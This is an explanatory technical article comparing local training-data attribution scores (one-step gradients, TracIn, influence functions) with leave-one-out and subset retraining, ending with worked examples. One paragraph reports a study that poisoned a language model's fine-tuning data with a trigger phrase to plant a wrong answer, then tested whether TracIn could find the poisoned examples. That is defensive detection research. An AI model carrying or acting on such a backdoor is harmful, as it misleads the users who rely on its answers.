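# Local and Global Measures of Training Data Influence: Why One-Step Attribution Scores Can Disagree with Retraining

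## Background: training, removal of data, and the two kinds of measurement

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set for its effect on something the trained model does. For example, if an image classifier mistakes a particular dog for a fish, an engineer may want to know which training images contributed to the error. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, data selection and paying data owners among the uses of attribution.

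There are two broad ways to score a training example's influence on a model. One is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results. The other is to keep the trained model and use quantities at or near its current state to calculate how a slight change would affect it. The second approach takes far less computation, and most practical methods rely on it, but its results often disagree with those from retraining.

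### How training works

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them, which we write together as θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how far the model's prediction on an example z is from the right answer, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(z; θ), lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly on its own. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

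Stochastic gradient descent repeats that move many times. Each update uses a minibatch, a small group of examples drawn from the training set:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average of ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) over the examples z in minibatch t)

The learning rate η scales the step. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently θ = 1, and the minibatch holds one example with loss ½(θ − 3)². The gradient is θ − 3 = −2. With η = 0.1, the update moves θ to 1.2, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.62. An example's effect on the model also depends on the parameter values when it is used. If θ had already been 3, the gradient would have been zero and the same example would not have changed θ.

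A full pass over the training set is an epoch. For example, 1,000 examples in minibatches of 50 make 20 updates per epoch (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). Training has converged when further updates barely change the loss, though engineers often stop sooner. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines both the initial parameters and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each and released about 7,000 checkpoints so that others could study how much the seed matters.

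### What the question leaves open

Attribution asks a counterfactual question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put it as what the model would predict if it had never had a given training point. They also showed that absence is one setting on a continuous dial. Training on n examples minimises their average loss, in which each example carries a weight of 1/n. Add an adjustable extra weight ε to one example z:

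(1/n) × (sum of ℓ(zᵢ; θ) over all n examples) + ε × ℓ(z; θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, ε = −1/n removes the example z, and ε = +1/n counts it twice. A method that computes the effect of a tiny ε can extrapolate from it to estimate the effect of removing z.

Even so, the question is incomplete. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence has no definite value until somebody fixes three things: the behaviour B to measure, the change P to make to the data, and the training process T that turns the change into another model. Write q for the query, the test input under examination, θ for the model as trained, and θₖ for the model that T produces after the change to example k. The influence of example k is then

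I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ) ]

where E is an average over whatever randomness the process contains.

Li and colleagues varied one choice at a time to find out how much each matters. They used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. This model is simple enough to have a single best solution, so they could compute the competing quantities to high precision, and a disagreement between two rankings could not come from imprecise estimates. They compared rankings by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

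The choice of which behaviour to measure is the easiest to overlook. Ranking training images by their effect on the query's loss and by their effect on its logit (the raw score for the right class, before the model converts its scores into probabilities) produced two rankings with a tau of only 0.408. Some substitutions are harmless, such as a "soft margin", which gave exactly the same ranking as the loss because it is a strictly monotone function of the loss. Every candidate starts from the same trained model, so the ranking depends only on the order of the end points, and a monotone function keeps that order.

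The choice of behaviour also affects attribution in large models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 school science questions, 500 of which were poisoned to teach it a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They then searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn, a method that adds up one-step scores over several checkpoints. When the behaviour was the logit of the answer, 95% of the top-ranked 5% of examples were poisoned. The figure was 57% for the loss over the whole response and 12% for the loss over the explanation alone, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

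Which examples matter also depends on what is done to them, so any claim that an example matters has to specify the change. On FashionMNIST, exact removal and a very small increase in weight gave nearly the same ranking (0.980), but agreement fell to 0.771 as the increase grew. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data of four language models by its influence on one behaviour, declining to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the behaviour much more, and in whichever direction was intended. Luo and colleagues note that rewriting does not test the influence estimate, because a rewritten example has a different gradient.

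The largest disagreement came from varying the training process. Li and colleagues used query loss as the behaviour throughout. When they compared one gradient step on an example with five steps, the rankings had a tau of 0.957. They then compared the single step with an influence function, which estimates how the optimum would shift if the example's weight changed slightly. Tau fell to 0.043, and the two lists of top-ranked examples shared only 38% of their members. A small neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, gave a tau of 0.058. The first model had none of the complications of deep learning, so even in a simple setting, two reasonable accounts of how training continues can produce nearly unrelated rankings.

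### Retraining without an example

Leave-one-out retraining takes the question at its word. The experimenter deletes one example, trains again, and records how the query's loss or output has changed:

effect of z on q = B(q; model trained without z) − B(q; model trained on everything)

Doing this for a whole training set takes one run per example, which Sindlinger and colleagues call infeasible at the scale of large language models. Experimenters therefore use small models and test only a sample of examples. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling attribution to larger problems, reports one such experiment on GPT2-small with 1,024 training sequences, using 50 randomly chosen removals and 50 seeds. Each seed has one run on the full data and one for each removal, all with the same initial parameters and shuffling, so measuring 50 examples takes 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs. The experiment uses many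 seeds because the effect of a single example varies from seed to seed. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of averaged reference expected leave-one-out.

Training again on the reduced data can mean two things. A cold start repeats the whole run from the original initialisation, while a warm start continues from the trained parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that both reach the same parameters when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, which usually have many equally good solutions, and the one that training finds depends on where it started.

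A model with two parameters shows how warm-start and cold-start retraining can differ. The parameters a and b both start at 0, and there are two training examples with squared-error losses. The first has zero loss when a + b = 2, and the second when a = 2. Training on both ends at a = 2, b = 0. If the second example is then deleted, warm-start retraining leaves the parameters unchanged, because the first example already has zero loss and so no gradient. In cold-start retraining, a and b rise together from 0 and stop at a = 1, b = 1. For a query whose output is a, the measured effect of the deletion is therefore 0 with a warm start and −1 with a cold start.

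In an early and much-cited comparison, Koh and Liang plotted influence function estimates against the results of leave-one-out retraining. They reported a close match for logistic regression on handwritten digits, where it makes no difference whether retraining starts from the trained parameters or from scratch. For a neural network, they plotted the 100 most influential examples and retrained from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps. This warm start is a milder test than retraining from scratch for a method that works near the trained model.

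### Retraining on many subsets

Removing one example among tens of thousands usually has a small effect, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. Another design removes many examples at once. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and then fitted a linear function for each query that predicts the model's output from which training images were present. The predictions for new random subsets correlated with the actual average outputs at above 0.99. The fitted weights can serve as attribution scores, but few people have the compute for 300,000 training runs.

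Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the design into a test that any attribution method can take, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The experimenter draws random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. The method under test predicts the output of each model by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. With τᵢ for the score of example i and f for the model's output on the query:

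g(S) = sum of τᵢ over the examples i in S

LDS = Spearman correlation, across S₁, …, Sₘ, between g(Sⱼ) and f(q; model trained on Sⱼ)

Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the numbers. Both range from −1 to 1.

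Take four training examples with scores A = 3, B = 1, C = 0 and D = −2, where a positive score predicts a higher output on the query. Four subsets of two, with invented outputs, might come out like this:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |

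The ranks differ by one in two rows. Without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The Pearson correlation of the same numbers is about 0.92. Multiplying every score by ten would change neither correlation. But a single bad score can change them, as Wang and colleagues warn, because it enters the sum for every subset that contains the example. If the method had given C a score of 10, the sums would have been 4, 13, 11 and 8, and the LDS would have dropped to 0.4.

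Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable average over many queries. Experimenters commonly use more compute than this because they train several models on each subset, often five, to average out the effect of the seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the LDS as the field's standard metric and says that evaluation stays at small scales because of the compute the LDS requires.

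### A small move or a new run

The measurements differ in the change they make to the data, and more deeply in the training process:

| Measurement | Change to the data | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| One-step score | One extra use of the example | One gradient step from the trained model |
| Influence function | A slight change in the example's weight | A small shift of the optimum near the trained model |
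| Leave-one-out, warm start | Removal of the example | More training from the trained parameters |
| Leave-one-out, cold start | Removal of the example | A whole new run |
| LDS | Removal of a large random part of the data | A whole new run for each subset |

The top two rows are local scores, which take the trained model as given and define the training process as a small move near it. Retraining from a cold start defines it as a new run, in which leaving out one example can alter every later update. A local score can therefore disagree with retraining for two reasons. It may estimate the small move poorly, which Li and colleagues call approximation error, or it may estimate the small move very well while the new run ends at a different model. Either can produce a low correlation between the score and the retraining result, so the correlation alone is not enough to identify the cause.

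## What local scores compute: one gradient step, or a small shift of the optimum

The one-step score and the influence function each take a few lines to derive, and the terms dropped in those derivations explain many of the cases where they fail.

### One gradient update

Start from the trained parameters θ and take one update on the example z alone:

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ)

If the step is short, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the distance moved. With R for whatever this misses,

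ℓ(q; θ′) − ℓ(q; θ) = ∇ℓ(q; θ) · (θ′ − θ) + R = −η ∇ℓ(q; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ) + R

The one-step score is −η ∇ℓ(q; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ). When the dot product is positive, the score is negative, so a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on q. Some methods flip the sign so that helpful examples get positive scores. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu et al., 2020) does this, and calls examples that lower the query's loss "proponents" and those that raise it "opponents".

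The dropped remainder R is mostly a second-order term. Write g for the gradient on z and C for the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss. Then

R ≈ ½η² (g · Cg)

The score's error grows with the square of the learning rate, the square of the gradient's length, and the curvature of the query's loss along the step. For a one-parameter model at θ = 1, a training example with loss ½(θ − 3)² has gradient −2, and a query with loss ½(θ − 2)² has gradient −1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the score is −0.2 and the true change in the query's loss is −0.18. With η = 1, the score is −2, which is impossible because the query's loss starts at 0.5 and can't go below zero. The true change is zero, because the step overshoots to θ = 3, which is as far from 2 as before.

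At ordinary learning rates the approximation can be very good. Pruthi and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate for each update and the actual change in loss on 100 test images. On the FashionMNIST model described earlier, Li and colleagues found that the estimated and true rankings agreed less as the step grew when the behaviour was the query's loss. The rankings stayed close when the behaviour was the logit, which in logistic regression is a linear function of the parameters and so has no remainder.

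Real updates use minibatches. To first order, the effects of the examples in a batch add up, so each example's share is its own dot product divided by the batch size. The second-order term is not a sum of separate effects, because it contains products of one example's gradient with another's. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) keeps this term to capture interactions between an example and the rest of the data. Keeping it reduces the error for a single update from order η² to order η³.

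### TracIn: adding up one-step scores

An example that the model has already learned well has a small gradient at the end of training, and therefore a small one-step score, even if it mattered a great deal earlier. TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, looks back over the run. Its idealised version assumes that each update uses one example. Every time training uses z, record how far the query's loss falls, and add up these amounts. Summed over all training examples, they equal the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Replacing each recorded fall with its first-order estimate gives

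TracIn(z, q) = sum of ηₜ ∇ℓ(q; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) over the updates t that use z

The exact sum needs the parameters at every update. In practice, engineers approximate it from a few saved checkpoints, as though each example had received one update at each checkpoint. In the MNIST experiment, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full sum better than scores from the last checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out.

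Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabelling 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and ranking all the training images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. This is good evidence that TracIn finds labelling errors, but the test doesn't compare its scores with the effect of removing an example and retraining.

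Pruthi and colleagues argue against that comparison. If the training set contains near copies of an example, deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter a lot. TracIn gives each copy a share of the credit.

However, TracIn leaves out how later training alters the effect of an early update. Each term measures the query's loss immediately after an update, at parameters taken from the recorded run. If training had skipped an early update on z, every later update would have started from different parameters and followed different gradients.

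Suppose the first update of a one-parameter model uses z and raises θ by 0.3. The next 50 updates use other examples, all with loss ½(θ − 1)², at η = 0.1. Each one moves θ a tenth of the way to 1, so it also shrinks the gap between this run and a run that skipped z by a tenth. After 50 updates the gap is 0.3 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0015. The example has almost no effect on the final model, but TracIn still counts the full effect of the first update. Pruthi and colleagues mention earlier work by Hara, Nitanda and Maehara that uses second derivatives to track an example's effect through minibatches that don't contain it. This amounts to differentiating through the run, which TracIn does not do.

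### Checking a score with a real training step

A one-step score predicts the effect of a training step, so it can be checked by taking that step. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used this test, which they call tail-patching, on a language model with 8 billion parameters that was too expensive to retrain. They start from the final checkpoint, keep the pretraining settings unchanged, train for one step on a single top-ranked example, and measure the change in the probability of the target text. They average this change over the ten top-ranked examples for each query and over 5,415 factual queries, such as a prompt asking which country a college is in.

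Tail-patching provides a local ground truth by measuring how one more training step on an example changes the finished model. That change may differ from the effect of training without the example, so an attribution method could do well on this test and still predict the results of retraining poorly.

Chang and colleagues first ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The sentences found by their own method, TrackStar, raised the target's probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact and 0.41% for those found by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. The sentences that state a fact are evidently not always the ones that move the model most towards it.

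Chang and colleagues then ranked the model's own pretraining corpus. The passages ranked highest by the dot product of gradients raised the target's probability by only 0.04%, even though the dot product is, to first order, the effect of a training step. Rescaling every gradient to the same length, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity, increased the figure to 1.95%, and TrackStar reached 2.11%. They acknowledge that theory gives little reason to expect this normalisation to help, and conclude that it removes noise. Without it, the method tended to retrieve long, irrelevant passages with very large gradients. The remainder R is also largest when gradients are large. Whatever the exact cause, a local score can be badly wrong even about the local effect it is meant to estimate.

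*LoRIF* applies tail-patching to models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, with two changes. It takes a single step on all the top-ranked examples as one batch, and it uses a hand-tuned learning rate because the original training batches were too large to reproduce. On GPT2-small, which is small enough to retrain, methods with higher tail-patch scores also had higher LDS values, in a roughly linear relationship. The main exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations instead of using gradients. *LoRIF* concludes that tail-patching can replace the LDS on models too large to retrain. That seems reasonable for choosing between gradient methods, although the evidence comes from one small model. The correlation does not show that a step on a particular example has the same effect as leaving that example out of training.

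### A small shift of the optimum

An influence function replaces the single step with a full re-optimisation, but for a tiny change in the data. The derivation that Koh and Liang give starts from the weighted objective introduced earlier. Write L(θ) for the average training loss and θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise L(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ). At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

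Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term becomes H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ. The second becomes ∇ℓ(z; θ), plus a piece multiplied by ε, which vanishes. Therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Multiplying by the query's gradient turns this shift in the parameters into a change in the query's loss:

dℓ(q; θ(ε))/dε = −∇ℓ(q; θ) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

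Removing z means setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the query's loss is (1/n) ∇ℓ(q; θ) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

The only structural difference from the one-step score is H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian describes how steeply the training loss rises in each direction. Its inverse shrinks movement in steep directions, where moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on other examples, and enlarges movement in flat ones. Koh and Liang showed the effect with a logistic regression that tells the digit 1 from the digit 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative. As a result, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7 when H⁻¹ is left out. Many of those images turn out to be harmful once it is included.

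The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- **A unique minimum.** Otherwise θ(ε) does not pick out a single model.
- **Convergence.** The derivation sets the gradient of the training loss at θ to zero.
- **An invertible Hessian.** The loss must be twice differentiable and must curve upwards in every direction, since inverting H means dividing by the curvature.
- **An infinitesimal change of weight.** The formula gives a slope at ε = 0, and using it for removal extends that slope in a straight line to −1/n.

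If training stops early, some gradient remains. Koh and Liang argue that, if the model is close to a minimum, this gradient adds the same shift for every z and so doesn't affect comparisons between examples. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, keep a term that Koh and Liang drop as small. The term is the product of the second derivatives of z's own loss and the distance the parameters would still move if training on the full data continued. It differs between examples, so it can change their ranking when the model is far from converged.

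Koh and Liang also tested influence functions on a support vector machine, another simple classifier. Its hinge loss consists of two straight lines joined at a corner, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. As a result, influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. When Koh and Liang calculated the scores from a slightly smoothed version of the loss, without retraining the model, the correlation with leave-one-out retraining was 0.95.

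Neural networks usually violate the first three assumptions, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, and a later section takes up the consequences.

### The Newton step

The assumption about infinitesimal weights causes errors even in simple models. Fitting θ to the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4 by minimising the sum of the losses ½(θ − x)² gives their mean, 1. Removing the 4 moves the mean to 0, a shift of −1. The influence function predicts a shift of −0.75, because it divides the gradient of the removed example's loss, 1 − 4 = −3, by the total curvature of all four losses, which is 4.

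The prediction falls short because it includes curvature that the removed example itself supplied. Once the 4 has gone, only three losses hold θ in place, and −3/3 gives the right answer. Dividing by the remaining curvature in this way is a Newton step. For a removed set T,

Influence function: θ + (Hessian of the summed loss over all examples)⁻¹ × (sum of ∇ℓ(z; θ) over z in T)

Newton step: θ + (Hessian of the summed loss over the remaining examples)⁻¹ × (sum of ∇ℓ(z; θ) over z in T)

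A Newton step approximates the loss on the remaining data with a quadratic function around θ and moves to the minimum of that function. When the loss is itself quadratic, as in ordinary linear regression, the step gives exactly the retrained model.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* why most people still use influence functions. Influence functions use the same inverse Hessian for every removal, whereas a Newton step needs a new inverse for each removed set. They are also additive, so the predicted effect of removing a set is the sum of the predictions for its members. The LDS calculation described earlier relies on the same kind of sum.

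### Where influence functions match retraining

The close match that Koh and Liang reported for logistic regression in 2017 came from a setting that fits the assumptions almost perfectly. Their model had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. A small penalty on large parameters guaranteed a single minimum, and each example carried only 1/55,000 of the total weight. They made the comparison for one misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it.

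Their neural network, a small convolutional one with 2,616 parameters, had not converged after 500,000 updates, and they had to modify its Hessian to make it invertible. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of warm-start retraining. Both experiments tested only the examples with the largest predicted effects, and agreement on these is a weaker result than agreement across the whole training set.

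For a long time, theory did little to explain such successes. Earlier guarantees required the loss to be strongly convex everywhere, meaning that its curvature never falls below some fixed positive amount. Logistic regression without a penalty does not meet this requirement, because its curvature shrinks towards zero as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty restores the guarantee, but realistic penalties are so small that the resulting error bounds are nearly useless.

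Rubinstein and Hopkins (ICML 2026) make assumptions about the loss only near the Newton step. Within some radius r of the point where the step lands, the curvature of the remaining loss must be at least 1/C. Along the step, the Hessian must change slowly enough that the gradient left over at the end is at most h. The product hC must also be smaller than r. The remaining loss then has a minimum within hC of the landing point, because moving a distance s away from that point adds an inward pull of at least s/C, which outweighs the leftover gradient once s exceeds hC. If the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model.

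To turn the conditions into numbers, they analysed logistic regression with n examples and d normally distributed features, removing k examples. The rates below ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and hold when k and d are both much smaller than √n:

| Removed set | Error of the Newton step | Gap between influence function and Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | kd / n² | (√(k³d) + √(kd³)) / n² |
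| Worst case | (k² + kd) / n² | (k² + √(kd³)) / n² |

For a single random removal from a model with 100 features, the gap is about ten times the error of the Newton step, so nearly all of the influence function's error comes from using the wrong Hessian. That error can still be small compared with the effect being estimated. Removing k random examples shifts the optimum by roughly √(kd)/n in this setting, which makes the influence function's relative error about (k + d)/n. So influence functions should work well when the number of removed examples and the number of features are both small compared with the size of the training set. The theorem doesn't cover Koh and Liang's MNIST model, because its images have 784 pixels, more than √55,000 (about 235). Rubinstein and Hopkins expect no sudden breakdown beyond the theorem's range, but they have not proved this.

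Much of the error comes from influence functions predicting effects that are too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a correction that takes little compute and keeps the scores additive. It adds up the Newton steps for removing each example on its own and multiplies the total by n/(n − k). They tested it by removing random examples from a synthetic dataset and from a set of film reviews, for which the model was a logistic regression on features from a fixed language model. Both the correction and the full Newton step matched retraining substantially more closely than ordinary influence functions did. The factor n/(n − k) is the same for all sets of size k, so it improves the predicted size of an effect without changing how sets of that size rank.

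The theorem is less useful for neural networks. When the loss is not convex, it still shows that a minimum exists near the Newton step, but training may not reach that minimum.

### How damping connects the two scores

When H has zero or negative curvature in some direction, the usual remedy is damping: adding a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry before inverting. The influence function then uses (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. In an appendix, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) expands this inverse as

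(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ)I − (1/λ²)H

The expansion is valid when λ is larger than every curvature in H. As λ grows, the second term becomes negligible next to the first, and the predicted change for a small extra weight ε on z becomes

−(ε/λ) ∇ℓ(q; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

This is a one-step score with learning rate ε/λ. Since ε/λ is the same for every example, heavy damping produces the one-step ranking.

At moderate values of λ, the outcome depends on the direction. Along a direction with curvature h, a damped influence function multiplies the product of the two gradients by 1/(h + λ). Here are the weights for one steep and one nearly flat direction:

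| Damping λ | Weight where curvature is 10 | Weight where curvature is 0.01 | Ratio of flat to steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.1 | 92 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | 1.1 |

Without damping, the flat direction counts a thousand times as much as the steep one. With λ = 100, the two count almost equally, as they do in a one-step score. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) describes damping as a soft limit on the contribution of directions with little curvature.

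*LoRIF* follows a common recommendation and sets λ for its baseline at a tenth of the average curvature. It also cites evidence that neural networks have a few directions with very high curvature and many that are nearly flat. The high-curvature directions raise the average, so most directions probably have curvature well below λ. A typical damped influence function would then treat most directions as a one-step score does, and correct for curvature only in the few where it is high.

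Wei and colleagues derive the same connection in the opposite direction. They start with a model that continues training under a penalty of (λ/2) × (distance moved)², and approximate the training loss near θ. Using only the gradient in this approximation gives the dot product divided by λ, and adding the Hessian gives a damped influence function. Bae and colleagues compare the penalty to limiting the number of gradient descent steps. λ therefore partly determines what the score estimates, though many implementations treat it as a numerical detail.

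### Approximating the curvature

For large models, the Hessian is too big to store. One layer of GPT2-small, with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, has about 2.4 million weights, so the Hessian for that layer alone would have more than 5 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix with a procedure that uses only its products with vectors. Most later methods begin by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), this matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that can have negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

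Three widely used methods simplify further:

- **TRAK** compresses each example's gradient by random projection, which mixes millions of entries into a much shorter list. It then estimates the curvature from the products of these short gradients with one another.
- **EK-FAC** keeps the full gradients but treats each layer separately. It builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For the GPT2-small layer above, they have about 10 million entries between them. A final step re-estimates the curvature along each of the resulting directions.
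- **TrackStar** divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, as the optimiser does during training, and then projects. Its curvature estimate mixes gradients from training examples with gradients from queries, which reduces the weight of features common to the whole task, such as the wording of a prompt template. Finally it scales every gradient to the same length, so its scores are similarities and no longer estimate the size of an effect.

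Agreement with retraining depends heavily on the curvature estimate. *LoRIF* compared several methods on GPT2-small, using the LDS with 100 random halves of the training data and five models for each half. The plain dot product of projected gradients scored 0.058. LoGRA, a relative of TRAK that combines projected gradients of the same size with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, scored 0.312, and TrackStar scored 0.262. EK-FAC, which uses unprojected gradients, scored 0.394 but took about 20 hours to answer queries that LoGRA answered in under four minutes.

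## A worked example in which the scores rank the same data in opposite orders

A one-step score and cold-start retraining can rank the same data in opposite orders even in a linear regression with three parameters, which is small enough to solve by hand.

### The data and the trained model

The model predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. All three parameters start at zero, and gradient descent minimises the sum of ½(w·x − y)² over 13 examples:

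| Examples | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Nine others | (1, 0, 0) | −2/9 each |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| One other | (0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |

Each example involves only one parameter, so each parameter can be fitted separately. The best w₁ is the average of its ten labels, which is 0. The best w₂ is the average of 1 and −1, also 0. Only C involves w₃, so the best w₃ is 2. The trained model is (0, 0, 2), and the Hessian of the training loss is diagonal with entries 10, 2 and 1, the number of examples that use each parameter.

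The query is x = (1, 1, 1), so the model's output on it is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 2. Raising any parameter by some amount raises this output by the same amount. At the trained parameters, the gradient of A's loss is 0 − 2 = −2 along w₁, and the gradient of B's loss is −1 along w₂. C's gradient is zero because the model predicts C's label exactly.

### Four answers for the same three examples

With a learning rate of 0.05, one step on A raises w₁ by 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, and one step on B raises w₂ by 0.05. A step on C does nothing.

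The influence function divides each gradient by the curvature. The loss here is a sum, so removing an example reduces its weight from 1 to 0. The predicted effects are 2/10 = 0.20 for A, 1/2 = 0.50 for B and 0/1 = 0 for C.

If we retrain from zero without A, w₁ settles at −2/9, the label of the nine remaining examples. Without B, w₂ settles at −1. Without C, nothing in the data involves w₃, so it stays at 0 and the output falls from 2 to 0. Retraining from the trained parameters gives the same results for A and B, but without C, w₃ starts at 2 and stays there.

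Every nonzero effect has the same direction (the example holds the output up), so the table gives only sizes:

| Measurement | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, learning rate 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Influence function | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Leave-one-out, warm start | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Leave-one-out, cold start | 0.22 | 1.00 | 2.00 | C, B, A |

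The one-step order is the reverse of the cold-start order, with a rank correlation of −1. The query's output is linear in the parameters, so the one-step score predicts the effect of a single step exactly, and approximation error can't explain the reversal.

### Steep directions respond first

We can see how the order of A and B changes by removing one of them and continuing training from (0, 0, 2) at the same learning rate. The model would stay at that point if trained on the full data, so any change in the output comes from the removal.

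| Steps | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.401 |

A ranks above B for the first four steps, but B ranks above A at the fifth. With A removed, w₁ has a curvature of 9, so each step covers 0.05 × 9 = 45% of the remaining distance to its new optimum. With B removed, w₂ has a curvature of 1, so each step covers only 5% of the remaining distance. After five steps, w₁ has moved 95% of the way to its new optimum and w₂ only 23%.

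The first step is the learning rate times the remaining curvature times the eventual move: 0.05 × 9 × 0.222 for A and 0.05 × 1 × 1 for B. A one-step score therefore measures how fast the model starts to move, and along a steep direction the model can start fast without going far. A smaller learning rate only delays the point at which B overtakes A. At a rate of 0.01, this happens at step 22.

Damping has a similar effect. With damping λ, the influence scores are 2/(10 + λ) for A and 1/(2 + λ) for B:

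| Damping λ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

A and B have equal scores when 2(2 + λ) = 10 + λ, which gives λ = 6. Above that, A is ahead again, and the ratio of A's score to B's approaches 2, as in the one-step score. The common setting of λ, a tenth of the average curvature, is about 0.43 here and keeps B ahead. C scores zero at every λ, so no amount of damping produces the cold-start order.

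Statisticians have long known that taking few steps has an effect similar to heavy damping. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies gradient descent with very small steps. After a time t (the number of steps times their size), gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the distance to the least-squares solution in a direction with curvature s. With a penalty of strength λ on the size of the parameters, the fraction is s/(s + λ). The two fractions are similar when λ = 1/t, and both are smallest in the flattest directions.

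This matters for influence functions because many programs compute the inverse Hessian in repeated small steps and stop early. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps of size α acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(αJ). In the example, with α = 0.05, four steps give 0.188 for A and 0.172 for B, although an influence function should rank B higher. A fifth step corrects the order, giving 0.194 for A and 0.205 for B.

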